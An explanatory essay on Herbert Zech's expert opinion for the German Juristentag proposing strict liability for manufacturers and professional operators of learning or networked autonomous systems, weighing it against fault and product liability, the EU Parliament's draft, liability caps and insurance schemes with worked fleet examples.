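# Herbert Zech's opinion for the German Juristentag on strict liability for autonomous digital systems

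## What was Zech asked, and what gap did he find in existing law?

Herbert Zech, a law professor in Berlin, published an expert opinion in 2020 on who is liable under civil law when a digital system that runs without human steering, such as a mobile robot, injures someone. He found that existing German law would leave some injured people without compensation. He proposed a new liability for the manufacturers and professional operators of learning or networked systems that directly control hardware. They would have to pay even if nobody had been careless and the product had no defect.

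Zech wrote the opinion for the Deutscher Juristentag, the German lawyers' congress. The association behind it was founded in 1860, has its office in Bonn and meets every two years in a different city, according to a press release from the regional court there (Landgericht Bonn, *Pressemitteilung 18/2021*, 2021). It has about 5,000 members from all the legal professions, according to the Deutscher Juristentag's *djt at a glance*. The Deutscher Juristentag (2025) describes the congress as the largest on legal policy in Europe. Attendees vote on recommendations for law reform, which are not binding, though the Landgericht Bonn notes that legislators have repeatedly adopted them.

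Each division of the congress debates one question, and the association commissions an expert opinion (Gutachten) in advance to prepare the debate. The civil law division's question was whether the decisions of digital autonomous systems call for rules on responsibility and liability. Zech's opinion is the first (pp. A 1 to A 112) in the volume by Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues, which contains the opinions for all six divisions.

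The pandemic prevented the debate planned for Hamburg from 16 to 18 September 2020. Hamburg instead hosted a forum on the pandemic and the law, according to the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer, the city's bar association. The congress took place in Bonn from 21 to 23 September 2022, when Zech's text was already two years old. Grasse (2022) writes in *Der djb beim 73. Deutschen Juristentag* that the divisions kept their Hamburg topics and that 1,400 to 1,500 people came, far fewer than usual.

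*Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) summarises Zech's argument in detail, with page references. It is by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group on digital law set up by the justice ministers of the German states, which rejected his proposal. Two texts by Zech from 2020 give background. *Risiken digitaler Systeme* is, according to its first footnote, a longer version of the opinion's technical chapter. *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* is a separate, shorter article on liability law.

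### Three kinds of liability

The default in German law is fault liability. Under section 823 of the Civil Code (BGB), whoever intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must pay for the harm. A cyclist who runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian is liable, but one who rode carefully and could not have stopped in time is not. Courts define negligence by working out duties of care, which are the precautions that someone who creates a danger has to take.

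Under the Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG), a manufacturer must pay when a defect in its product kills or injures someone or damages property. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect. If the brakes of a new bicycle fail because of a bad weld, the rider doesn't have to show that anyone in the factory was careless, but must prove the defect and that it caused the fall.

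Victims have a parallel claim against manufacturers under section 823. Under Federal Court of Justice case law since 1968, once a victim has proved a defect, the manufacturer must show that it broke no duty. The victim must still prove the defect, as the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ points out, and a manufacturer whose product had no defect is liable under neither rule.

Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) applies to dangers that the law permits. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), for example, the keeper of a car must pay for harm caused by its operation, even if nobody drove carelessly. The keeper's liability has a statutory maximum, and compulsory insurance ensures that someone can pay the victim. In July 2021, between the opinion and the Bonn debate, a federal act on autonomous driving extended this liability to the keepers of all autonomous vehicles. It also raised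 the maximum, because victims of driverless cars have no driver to sue. Other statutes impose strict liability for dangers such as aircraft, nuclear plants and genetic engineering.

Courts cannot add to that list. Strict liability is an exception to the fault principle, and people need to be able to foresee whether it will apply to them, so German law reserves new cases for the legislature. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ traces this rule to a Federal Court of Justice ruling of 25 January 1971. Under this rule, the group explains, courts may not extend section 833 BGB, which makes the keeper of an animal strictly liable, to learning robots, even though a robot resembles an animal in that its keeper cannot fully predict it. The group refers to the opinion at A 66 on this point. Until the legislature acts, the victim of an autonomous system can rely only on liability for fault or defects,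 unless an existing strict liability statute applies.

### Robots, learning and networks

In his article, Zech declines to treat advanced digital systems as legal persons, as some legal writers have proposed, at least to the extent that a victim could sue them. He regards the systems as increasingly complex and powerful tools, and thinks the law can continue to judge their use on that basis. Under this view, only people and companies can owe compensation, and the task is to decide which of them should.

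The opinion offers a test for finding gaps in existing law. According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“'s summary, Zech describes liability law as a way of steering risk through people's behaviour, which works only if the liable person can influence the risk (A 13 to A 15). He then names robotics, learning ability and connectivity as what has changed about digital systems (A 18).

Robotics joins software to sensors and moving parts, so a program can injure people directly rather than only through a human who acts on its output. Zech's technical paper gives the early example of the Therac-25, a medical radiation machine of the 1980s in which a programming error injured patients. Since then, robots have become more mobile and meet people more often, in traffic, in homes and perhaps in care. According to Zech, whether this raises the risk of injury depends on how risky the older way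 of doing the job was, and a robot with good sensors may avoid collisions that a cruder machine would cause.

Learning ability means that a system derives some of its rules of behaviour from data, rather than having a programmer write them all. Its behaviour is harder to predict because the programmer no longer knows every rule it will follow. Programmers can limit what the system may learn, but it is difficult to build limits that provably hold. Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Zech gives the example of an image recognition system that has accidentally learned to read the captions instead of the pictures.

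Learning also creates a problem of proof after an accident. Zech argues that an ordinary user's inability to explain the machine matters little, because a court can appoint an expert, as it would for a car. The problem arises when the expert cannot explain it either. Reconstructing what a system had learned would require a log of its training data, and a constant stream of sensor data may exceed the available storage. Methods for explaining a network's behaviour help somewhat, but they produce only simplified statements that hold with a certain probability. In January 2020 Zech still expected learning robots to come into widespread use only in the future, so this part of his diagnosis was a forecast.

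Zech considers connectivity the hardest of the three for liability law. A networked robot acts partly on data from other machines and from platforms. Faulty data can reach it by accident, or an attacker can use the network to interfere with it (A 47). Either way, the cause of an injury may lie far from the machine that inflicted it, with any number of people whose systems supplied data. But Zech thinks one can nearly always identify the robot that did the damage, though it may remain unclear why it behaved as it did. This limit to the problem matters a good deal for the rest of his argument.

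Automation and machine learning change who controls the risk. The driver of a conventional car decides how it moves. As automation increases, the driver loses influence to the programmer, and once the system learns, the programmer shares that influence with whoever trains it. Suppliers of live data also gain some influence. A manufacturer that trains the system itself keeps its central position, but if the customer does the training, the customer takes over part of the control, though the manufacturer still decided how much the system could learn (A 83).

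Customers also differ in how much control they have over an automated machine. A consumer or a small business may have little or none, while a company that runs a fleet of vehicles has the control and expertise to train them and decide what they connect to. Zech complains at A 51 and A 83 that liability law has not yet responded to this shift.

### Where a claim fails

In a hypothetical case, a small delivery robot run by a parcel company swerves on a city pavement and breaks a pedestrian's wrist. The manufacturer programmed and trained the robot, which keeps learning in use and receives data about obstacles from a traffic platform and the company's other robots.

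Her lawyer would look first at section 7 StVG. If the robot counts as a vehicle under that rule, the parcel company pays as its keeper and the matter is settled. But the parties could well argue about whether a machine that moves along the pavement at walking pace counts as a vehicle. Suppose the court decides it does not.

The remaining basis for liability is fault. Zech accepts at A 54 that section 823 can in principle deal with physical harm from autonomous systems, and the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ lists the duties of care he has in mind: careful programming, training (including the choice of training data) and monitoring (A 56). These duties can achieve a lot. For example, if the parcel company had ignored complaints about swerving robots, the pedestrian would win.

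If the operator had instead chosen a sound model, installed every update and watched its fleet, the pedestrian could not show a breach of duty. The working group, which opposed Zech's remedy, had recognized the same difficulty in 2019. The more independently a system acts, the less its operator does while it is running, so there may be no operator conduct on which to base a fault claim.

She could also look for fault elsewhere. Perhaps the platform reported a clear pavement where there was a building site, or another company's robot passed on a false position. At A 57 and A 58, Zech describes how having so many possible contributors can make it impossible to identify the person responsible. If the manufacturer, operator and user have all done their duty, and the victim cannot prove that some third party caused the accident, she bears the loss herself. The gap is that she cannot show that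 anyone did something wrong, even though she knows whose robot hit her and who built it.

Her other route is product liability, which Zech thinks can still apply because a system that learns can have a defect. He would see a design defect if the programmer let a robot go on learning in traffic without any safeguards (A 70 f.), and another defect if a networked product had too little protection against attack (A 72). Mistakes in training can also count as defects where training is part of manufacture.

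According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, Zech holds at A 73 that the victim must prove the product was defective when the manufacturer put it on the market. This is close to impossible for a robot that has spent a year learning on the street. If it swerves, the cause may be bad training in the factory or something it learned last month. If the robot is networked, the cause could equally be faulty data from outside.

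This account seems too pessimistic in one respect. Under section 1 of the Product Liability Act, it is a defence that the defect arose later, and the manufacturer has to prove it. The pedestrian would still have to prove that there was a defect, and a year of learning in the street would give the manufacturer plenty of material for arguing that it arose later. The problem therefore remains, but it is most serious for the parallel claim under section 823, where the statute doesn't give the victim this help.

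Courts may not create strict liability without legislation, but they can shift the burden of proof. Zech suggests that a court could draw on three provisions of the Civil Code that already presume fault, those on employers, people with a duty to supervise others and owners of collapsing buildings (A 60). From these it could derive a presumption that the harm resulted from a breach of duty by the manufacturer or operator. He also considers a similar presumption that the product was defective (A 74). Either presumption would considerably improve the injured person's position. In his article, Zech recommends that courts adapt duties of care and rules of proof as a short-term response.

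He expects new duties and presumptions to bring only partial relief, because those who run the risk would still not bear all of it (A 82 and A 85, as cited in the working group's summary). The parcel company could rebut a presumption of breach by producing its maintenance records and showing that it had done everything a careful operator does. The manufacturer could do the same with its training records. If both succeed, the pedestrian is again left without compensation, because a shifted burden of proof can help her when the facts are unclear but not when they show that everyone was careful.

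Judge-made rules also take years to settle. Until then, neither victims nor companies can be sure of their legal position, and Zech writes that this uncertainty is disastrous for incentives. Judges know less about a new technology than the people who build it, yet they have to decide how much risk is tolerable. They also decide after the event, when a danger looks more obvious than it did before. A court could avoid these problems by setting the duties of care so high that hardly anyone could meet them. Zech objects that this would indirectly introduce something close to strict liability and would move a decision from the legislature to the judges.

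Development risks are dangers that nobody could have known about when the product went on sale. No one is negligent for failing to guard against them, and the Product Liability Act expressly excuses the manufacturer. If a robot swerved into a pedestrian because of a quirk in its learning method that no engineer had yet discovered, she would lose against the manufacturer under both rules, regardless of who had to prove a breach. Under the strict liability that Zech proposes at A 85, the learning or networked system itself would count as the source of danger, and she would not need to prove a breach or a defect.

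## Why does Zech think strict liability suits risks that nobody can yet measure?

Under Zech's proposal, someone would have to pay for the damage from the robot's swerve even though no engineer could have known what would cause it. Zech defends the rule mainly by its effect on companies before any accident happens. Although it looks hard on them, since nobody can guard against an undiscovered danger, it would give them a reason to study their machines and make them safer, or to keep them out of use until they have.

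According to a brief summary by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, Zech writes at A 85 that strict liability would shift the assessment of risk from the state to those with special expertise. His articles give the full reasoning. In *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* (2013), he argued that all new technologies should be subject to strict liability for 20 years after each became public, whereas the opinion's proposal covers only digital systems. He restates the argument for these systems in a German article of 2020 and in *Liability for AI* (2021).

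### Who knows the risk

In the 2021 article, Zech argues that liability law should lead people to take risks whose benefits outweigh the harm and avoid the rest, rather than try to prevent every accident. Someone therefore has to estimate both the benefit and the harm. Developers of a new technology know more about it than legislators, judges or bystanders, but even they are still learning.

Under fault liability, judges estimate the risk when they set duties of care, weighing an activity's social benefit against its dangers. Legislators do the same when they write safety duties into a statute. In 2013, Zech accepted that this works where people understand how the conduct causes the harm. With a new technology, the research has to come first, and until it is done nobody can prescribe precautions against unknown dangers. Hindsight can also lead judges to err the other way and hold a careful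 company liable.

Under fault liability, victims bear any harm that occurs despite the required precautions. This can be sensible where victims can protect themselves, because it gives them a reason to do so. But a pedestrian doesn't know what a learning robot is likely to do, and can't avoid such robots once they are everywhere. In a footnote to his 2020 article, Zech suggests that legislators could create ways to avoid the risk, for instance by requiring manufacturers to offer a version that doesn't learn or a switch that turns learning off. Without such options, he argues, fault liability promotes a new technology at the expense of the people it injures, as it may have done in early industrialisation. He finds this unacceptable today, partly because it is unjust and partly because the public may turn against the technology.

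### What changes when the company always pays

Under strict liability, the company has to weigh the benefit of running its robots against all the harm they can be expected to cause, and it can draw on knowledge that the state lacks. Zech applies this reasoning only to manufacturers and operators with such knowledge, not to consumers, who have none.

Strict liability affects how much a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Under fault liability, an operator that took proper care pays nothing, however many trips its robots make. Under strict liability, every extra trip adds to the damages the operator can expect to pay, so it has a reason to drop trips that are not worth the risk. Economists call this an effect on the activity level.

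Strict liability also gives companies a reason to make their designs safer, because they have to pay for every accident. Under fault liability, a company that has already met its duty of care gains nothing by preventing more accidents. Not every liable company can improve the technology itself, but Zech expects contracts, such as patent licences between manufacturers and developers, to pass the incentive on to those that can.

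He adds that people may accept a new technology more readily if they know they will be compensated. He states this as a fact in the German article, but in the English one he says only that acceptance might increase. He gives no evidence for it in either, and it carries less weight than the argument about incentives.

### A robot fleet in figures

The following example is not Zech's. A robot fleet earns its operator €100,000 a year before the cost of precautions. It could cause one accident, with damage of €50 million. Without precautions, the chance of this is 0.36% a year, so the expected harm is €180,000 a year. Ordinary care costs €10,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.24%. For a further €25,000 a year, the operator can develop the robots' software, which cuts the chance to 0.1%. Courts require only ordinary care.

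| Operator's choice | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Operator's result under fault liability | Operator's result under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | €0 | €180,000 | −€80,000 | −€80,000 |
| Ordinary care | €10,000 | €120,000 | €90,000 | −€30,000 |
| Ordinary care and development | €35,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €15,000 |
| No fleet | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The last column also gives the result for society, because it includes all the harm, whoever bears it.

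Under fault liability the operator takes ordinary care, since it would otherwise have to pay for accidents, and expects to keep €90,000. Spending on development would reduce this to €65,000, because it would only prevent accidents that the operator doesn't have to pay for. The operator therefore runs the fleet unimproved, at a social loss of €30,000 a year. Under strict liability the operator would bear that loss itself. Paying for development would turn the loss into a gain of €15,000, so the operator would pay for it. If no such improvement existed, the operator would do better to shut the fleet down.

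A judge who had all these figures would see that €25,000 of development prevents €70,000 of expected harm, and would require it, so the company would build the same robot under fault liability as under strict liability. But even this judge could not stop a fleet that isn't worth running. If the fleet earned only €80,000, the operator would still keep €45,000 under fault liability after paying for care and development, while society would lose €5,000. The argument about activity levels therefore holds even if courts are well informed, but the argument about safer development depends on Zech's premise that courts know less than the company.

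The example also assumes that the operator could actually pay €50 million, which in practice would take insurance.

### Dangers that the company cannot see either

Schäfer and Ott, whose textbook on the economic analysis of private law Zech cites, dispute that companies have this advantage when a danger is truly unknown. A company that can't recognise a danger can't take it into account, so making it liable would compensate the victim without preventing harm.

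Zech replies that ignorance of a risk is a matter of degree. A company that uses a new technology can at least tell that it may bring new dangers, and it can wait until researchers know more. In his 2013 article, Zech cites the legal scholar Koziol, who thought liability for development risks defensible if one could at least recognise that the risks were unknowable. Zech also quotes the American legal scholar Richard Posner, who observed that new activities usually have good substitutes. A parcel company, for instance, can still deliver by van. The best way to limit accidents may therefore be to keep a new activity small while people learn to do it safely.

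The company can also do the research itself. Suppose the operator in the example thinks the improved robots are equally likely to have a yearly accident chance of 0.05% or 0.2%. Under strict liability, it would gain €40,000 a year in the first case and lose €35,000 in the second, an average gain of €2,500. If a test could show which figure was right, the operator would run the fleet only if the chance was 0.05%, and its average gain would rise to €20,000. It would pay up to €17,500 a year to find out. Under fault liability, the answer would be worth nothing to the operator as long as courts kept requiring only ordinary care.

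In the 2013 article, Zech points out that Schäfer and Ott partly accept this argument. They write that liability for unforeseeable harm would lead companies to spend money on research, and that society should want someone to investigate apparently harmless activities. Their example is asbestos, which people long thought safe. But they doubt that the person who causes the harm is usually the right one to do the research, because someone who runs a public building containing asbestos would be unlikely to start a research programme. Zech answers that this objection fails where people can at least recognise the danger in the abstract.

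Asbestos seems to mark a limit to Zech's argument, because a building owner who suspected nothing had no reason to hold back. The manufacturer of a learning robot, by contrast, knows that the robot's behaviour can change in unforeseen ways and has the means to test it. But the manufacturer still doesn't know how large the risk is, and Zech concedes that it therefore can't determine the best activity level with sufficient certainty. If it overestimates the risk, it will keep a useful fleet off the street, and if it underestimates the risk, it will run a harmful one.

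Zech's proposal has precedents, because German legislators have imposed liability for unknown dangers before. According to Zech, they made drug companies liable for such dangers in response to the severe birth defects caused by the sedative Contergan (thalidomide). In 1990 they introduced strict liability for genetic engineering, partly because they doubted that scientists could reliably recognise its risks. For genetically engineered products, the statute removes the development risk defence that manufacturers otherwise have. However, Zech offers no data on whether these laws made companies more careful.

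### Would companies stop innovating?

A company that might owe millions for an accident it couldn't foresee may decide not to launch the product. Zech calls this the most important argument against strict liability. He replies that strict liability still allows the technology and makes the company decide whether it is worth its risks. Direct regulation would be more restrictive. If officials can't assess a danger and want to be cautious, they may have to ban the technology. They could instead require a licence, but they would need to know something about the risk to decide who gets one. Under strict liability, companies can go ahead without permission. Zech calls this a "freedom-emphasising uncertainty rule", a term he borrows from the legal scholar Spiecker genannt Döhmann.

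Zech had made a related point in 2013 about courts that set duties of care impossibly high. He explained that a person whose rights are threatened by a breach of duty can ask a German court to forbid the conduct. If nobody can meet the duty, the courts have in effect banned the activity, whereas strict liability leaves it lawful.

The comparison with a ban is sound, but it isn't an argument against keeping fault liability, as some critics want. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, for example, wants fault and product liability with easier rules of proof, and in 2019 it also relied on product approval to control the dangers. For most companies that would be cheaper than strict liability. Zech's fleet example is a better argument against this alternative. Under fault liability, the €120,000 of expected harm remains and pedestrians bear it. If a fleet is profitable only because pedestrians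 bear that harm, society is better off without the fleet.

This holds only if the operator's earnings reflect the whole benefit of the fleet. If the robots also replaced delivery vans, residents would gain quieter streets but nobody would pay the operator for them, and strict liability could then lead the operator to close a fleet worth having. In 2013, Zech discussed the similar problem that competitors can take away an innovator's profit and leave the innovator with the liability. His answer was the patent, which gives the inventor exclusive use of an invention for a time. He acknowledged that a patent doesn't protect against rival products that do the same job in another way. A patent also wouldn't pay the operator for quieter streets.

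The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ worries most about how strict liability would affect manufacturers. A manufacturer doesn't decide where or for how long a robot runs after selling it. The group argues that manufacturers therefore could not calculate their liability in advance, might be unable to insure it, and might never develop the product. Zech agrees that the liability must be calculable, and relies on clearly defined conditions and a cap to make it so. Neither he nor the group gives figures on how many products existing strict liability has kept off the market, so we can only guess at the size of the deterrent effect.

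### Harder to prove, or more dangerous?

The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ also objects to the basis of the proposal. German law reserves strict liability for things that create a "special danger". According to the group, such things are generally especially likely to cause harm or can cause especially great harm. The group thinks opacity, learning and connectivity mainly make it harder to find out whose conduct caused an injury. It considers this a procedural problem that legislators should solve with rules of evidence, if necessary by reversing the burden of proof.

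The group thinks duties to program, train, maintain and monitor a system carefully can contain the risk from its autonomy. An autonomous system may also reduce accidents, it argues, if it makes fewer or less serious mistakes than a person doing the same job. Whether a system is especially dangerous can therefore only be judged product by product, and strict liability already applies to autonomous cars and drones. Buiten and Pullen (2022), in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe*, likewise argue that using AI doesn't necessarily create the inherent risks that strict liability usually covers, and they consider its use generally safer.

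This objection does not fit Zech's account of learning well. According to the group's summary, he writes at A 42 that learning systems carry a particular risk of harm through unforeseeable circumstances. That risk concerns how accidents happen, which is a separate matter from proof. The group took a similar view in 2019, when it described self-learning systems as more prone to cause damage. It left open whether its rejection of strict liability for manufacturers should extend to these systems, since few were ready for the market.

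Robotics is a further difficulty for the group's argument that Zech's risks do not concern the potential for harm. Zech calls robotics a new path of damage, because no person stands between the program's mistake and the injury. The group lists robotics in its summary among the features that cause difficulties for victims, but does not mention it when making this argument.

Still, a robot whose behaviour is hard to foresee may cause few accidents. Zech's two points show that learning robots can cause harm in new ways, but not that they cause more of it. His case therefore depends on whether uncertainty can itself be a special danger. In 2013, he argued that it can, just as a high probability of harm or great potential damage can, and he gave genetic engineering as an example. He cites a passage in a textbook by Larenz and Canaris for uncertainty, and the group cites the same passage for the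 other two grounds. If uncertainty counts, legislators can impose strict liability before accident figures are available. Under the group's test, they would have to wait for evidence that a particular product is dangerous.

Better rules of evidence would not change the result in the fleet example, where the operator can prove that it took ordinary care. The group reports the argument about activity levels in its literature review, but in its own assessment it answers the argument only partly, by saying that the user rather than the manufacturer decides how much a system is used. This is a reason to doubt that the manufacturer should be liable, but it does not weaken the case for making a professional operator liable.

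Robots may be safer than people, which raises a more awkward problem for Zech. If a delivery robot replaces a van, the van's keeper is already strictly liable, so applying the same rule to both gives the safer one a cost advantage. But if the robot replaces a bicycle courier, who pays only when at fault, only the robot's operator would be strictly liable. A parcel company might then keep the courier even if the robot would injure fewer people.

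## Who would pay under the proposal, up to what limit, and where does insurance come in?

Under Zech's proposal, both the parcel company and the manufacturer of the swerving robot would be strictly liable, according to the summary by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ (A 99 ff.). This liability would apply to any system that directly controls hardware, if the system can learn, is networked, or both.

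The hardware condition excludes a chatbot that gives bad advice. The rule also doesn't cover a welding robot that repeats a fixed program and has no network connection. It does cover a learning robot mower in a private garden, but only the manufacturer would be strictly liable. The owner would still be liable only if at fault.

In his 2021 article, Zech limits operator liability to companies whose main business purpose is the operation of digital systems, and refers to A 101 of the opinion. A company that runs a fleet of automated vehicles is the standard case. A supermarket that cleans its floors with a learning robot would presumably not be strictly liable, since its main business is selling groceries. A parcel company is harder to classify. If robots make nearly all its deliveries, running them is its main business, but a large carrier with thousands of van drivers and forty robots could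 argue that its main business is moving parcels. If that argument succeeded, the carrier would not be strictly liable, although it may well know more about robots than a start-up that only operates robots.

### Why manufacturers come first

Zech argues that liability should follow control of the risk. In the 2021 article, he says that control requires a person to contribute to causing the harm, know about the risk, and be able to change the conduct that creates it, either by taking more care or by engaging in the activity less. The owner of an automated machine usually lacks this control because they can only choose whether to use it, and Zech expects even that choice to become difficult as digital systems spread.

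The opinion bases its choice of liable parties on the economic idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can reduce the risk most easily (A 88 ff.). Zech concludes that strict liability should fall primarily on producers because they can still change the design (A 100, A 101).

German car owners are a counterexample, since they are strictly liable even if they know nothing about engines. Zech accepts that strict liability can also be justified as a way to spread losses evenly among all owners through compulsory insurance, even if it does little to prevent accidents. He doubts that this would work for the owners of digital systems. There may be too many systems to insure, and the owners' premiums would also have to cover accidents caused by distant data suppliers, who would pay nothing.

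The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ would spare the manufacturer instead. A manufacturer earns money once, when it sells the robot, while the operator benefits for as long as the robot runs, and the group thinks whoever keeps benefiting should bear the risk. It adds that no German statute makes a manufacturer pay regardless of a defect, even for aircraft, railways or medicines. If a manufacturer keeps sending updates after the sale, the group would extend only its liability for defects to cover that period.

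The point about earnings is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer can add the expected cost of accidents to the selling price. But a buyer who runs the robot day and night would then pay the same as one who uses it only on Sundays, and would have no reason to use it less unless the operator is also liable.

### The European Parliament's draft

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI systems. It attached a complete draft, based largely on a report by Axel Voss, a German member. The draft focused on the operator's liability because, the Parliament reasoned, the operator decides whether, when, where and for what purpose a system runs, and profits from it.

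The draft covered two kinds of operator. A front-end operator, such as the parcel company, benefits from the system's operation and has some control over its risk. A back-end operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support. This would include many manufacturers that maintain and update their software. If a system had several operators, the victim could claim the full loss from any of them.

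Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. Under Voss's version of the draft, described in his factsheet *Haftung des Betreibers* (2020), their only defence would have been force majeure, and liability insurance would have been compulsory for every high-risk system. For all other systems, liability would have depended on fault, which the law would have presumed. The operator could have rebutted the presumption by proving that it had taken due care, or that the system had been activated without its knowledge. The operator would also have had to pay for damage done by a hacker who had disappeared or had no money.

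An annex was meant to list all high-risk systems. Voss had proposed drones, highly automated vehicles, traffic management systems, "autonomous robots" and cleaning machines for public places. The Parliament deleted his list and adopted an empty annex. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ infers that the Parliament could not agree on where the new liability was needed. The pedestrian with the broken wrist would probably have benefited from Voss's list. Under the adopted text, she could have relied only on the presumption of fault, which a careful operator can rebut.

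Zech's rule needs no such list, because it defines the covered systems by their features. The working group rejects general clauses that leave courts to identify the dangerous systems, but its objection is to a clause based on "high risk". A court can decide much more easily whether a robot can learn and has a network connection than whether it poses a high risk.

Zech himself objects to how the draft treats producers. Under its definition, a back-end operator counts as an operator only if the EU's Product Liability Directive does not "already" cover its liability. Zech sees two possible readings of this condition. It could exclude any company to which the directive applies in general, in which case manufacturers would fall outside the draft and the pedestrian could hold only the parcel company strictly liable. Or it could exclude a company only where the directive covers the particular damage,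 in which case a manufacturer would fall outside the draft only if its product had a defect, and would be strictly liable if it had none. Because the first reading would exempt the company with the most control over the design, Zech would rather write strict liability for producers of clearly defined high-risk systems into product liability law itself.

Consumers' liability is also disputed. The working group thinks the definition of a front-end operator would normally include someone who merely uses an AI system, though it notes that Zech disagreed in a 2022 article. Burchardi, a legal scholar the group cites, supported strict liability but wanted to exempt end users because they can do little to make a system safer, which is much the same reason Zech gives.

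### What a cap buys, and what it costs

Zech relies on a cap to make strict liability calculable. According to the 2020 article, the cap is also meant to make the liability insurable. He names no amount in either article.

German law already has a wide range of maximums:

| Statute | Death and injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Road Traffic Act, ordinary driving (section 12) | €5 million | €1 million |
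| Road Traffic Act, automated or autonomous driving (section 12) | €10 million | €2 million |
| Environmental Liability Act (section 15) | €85 million | €85 million |
| Product Liability Act (section 10) | €85 million | no maximum |

The Parliament's draft would have set lower caps of €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. The maximum in the Product Liability Act is being phased out because EU law no longer allows one for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

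The German maximums limit only the strict claim, so a victim who can prove fault under section 823 can claim the rest. The road traffic maximum applies to each accident, while the one for products applies to all injuries from the same defect. This difference could matter more to a robot manufacturer than the amount, because if ten thousand robots share a flaw in their learning method, a limit per accident doesn't cap the manufacturer's total liability.

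A cap on liability can remove the operator's incentive to make its fleet safer. In the fleet example, suppose a statute limits strict liability to €10 million per accident, while the accident would still cause €50 million of damage. The operator's expected payment falls from €120,000 to €24,000 a year with ordinary care, and from €50,000 to €10,000 with the improved software. Developing the software would now save the operator €14,000 a year and cost €25,000, so the operator runs the unimproved fleet and keeps €66,000 a year. Victims bear €96,000 a year in expected harm above the cap, and society loses €30,000, as it did under fault liability.

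A cap therefore makes liability easier to insure but weakens the incentive that was supposed to make strict liability better than fault liability. Zech doesn't discuss this drawback in either article.

How much is lost depends on the level of the cap. In the example, development pays again once the cap exceeds about €18 million, far less than the full damage. A limit of €10 million, as for automated cars, is too low, and one of €85 million would make no difference. But a legislator would need the company's figures to find the right level, and Zech's argument assumes that the state doesn't have them. The problem arises only in disasters. An ordinary accident, such as one that breaks someone's wrist, costs far less than any of these limits, so the operator would still bear the whole loss.

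A cap also leaves the insurer unsure how likely an accident is, even though it limits the most the insurer could have to pay. In the version of the example where the improved robots are equally likely to have a yearly accident chance of 0.05% or 0.2%, the insurer would expect to pay either €25,000 or €100,000 a year without a cap, and either €5,000 or €20,000 with a cap of €10 million. The sums are smaller with the cap, but the higher figure is still four times the lower one. Only experience with the robots can narrow that range.

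In 2020, insurance scholars were still debating how widely the model used for cars could be applied. Armbrüster, who teaches law in Berlin, asks whether the combination of strict liability and compulsory insurance for car keepers can survive, and whether legislators might extend it to areas that have neither. He points to that year's Karlsruher Forum, where Gerhard Wagner and Robert Koch gave papers on these issues. The working group's warning that manufacturers might find no insurance is also tentative, and the group cites no insurer that has refused to cover a robot.

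### Making sure that someone can pay

Strict liability has little effect on a company with few assets. Suppose a limited company with €25,000 in assets owns a fleet, and its owners take out the profits every year. If an accident causes €50 million of damage, the company goes bankrupt and the victims get almost nothing. If the company takes ordinary care, its expected payment is €60 a year. Zech warns of such "plundering strategies" and offers two remedies.

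One option is compulsory liability insurance, as for cars. The company remains liable, but an insurer must pay on its behalf. Zech thinks this works best for small risks that occur in large numbers. The other option is proof of financial cover, which German law requires for certain industrial plants and for genetic engineering. The company has to show in advance that it could meet a claim, for instance through an insurance policy or a bank guarantee. Zech doesn't say which he would choose for robots. Compulsory insurance seems to suit a fleet of delivery robots that occasionally knocks someone over, while proof of cover seems to suit a single large machine that could wreck a factory.

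Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because an insured operator pays a premium instead of damages. The operator gains from safer robots only if its insurer charges less for them. If every fleet paid the same premium per robot, no operator would save anything by spending €25,000 on better software.

### Insurance in place of liability

The third instrument would replace liability. Its model is Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work, which pays injured employees directly. Zech discusses such a scheme at A 105 to A 110 of the opinion, and his articles explain how it could work.

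The victim would no longer have to show who caused the harm. According to the 2020 article, it would be enough that a digital system covered by the scheme was an essential condition of the injury. The pedestrian would have to show that the robot led to her wrist injury, but she could be compensated without anyone finding out whether the swerve came from the factory, the street or the traffic platform.

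Everyone could be insured, but only those who know enough to influence the risk would contribute, which Zech takes to mean manufacturers and professional operators. Zech adds in 2021 that, in return, they would no longer be liable to victims. A public body would run the scheme, similar to the Berufsgenossenschaften, which insure German employers' workforces and issue safety rules. Zech sees a further advantage in such a body, which would collect information on accidents from the whole industry and could make it public. Under strict liability, much of that knowledge might stay inside the companies.

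Insurance could lead to moral hazard, since people take less care when somebody else pays for the damage. To counter this, Zech suggests that the insurer could reclaim the money from a company that caused the accident by breaching a duty (recourse). It could also put contributors into risk classes and charge more after certain kinds of misconduct. Recourse would again require proving who did what, but Zech points out that an insurer can face a robot manufacturer on more equal terms than a pedestrian can.

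Zech doesn't want this scheme yet, because liability works as long as someone can trace the cause of an accident. He intends it for a later time, when so many machines depend on each other's data that nobody can tell which of them was responsible. If no one can be identified, victims go uncompensated and careless companies pay nothing. If only the robot that struck the victim can be identified, its manufacturer and operator pay for everything, and a supplier of faulty data has no reason to become more careful.

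The second situation seems much more likely for physical injuries, since Zech says that one can always identify the machine that did the damage. Under strict liability, the pedestrian would then already have someone to sue. The insurance would have to fix the incentive for the distant data supplier, and it is not clear that it could. If the cause is untraceable, the insurer can't take recourse against the supplier either. And if only manufacturers and professional operators contribute, the data supplier still pays nothing. The scheme would have to charge data suppliers too, and Zech says in the 2021 article that their liability still needs thorough study.

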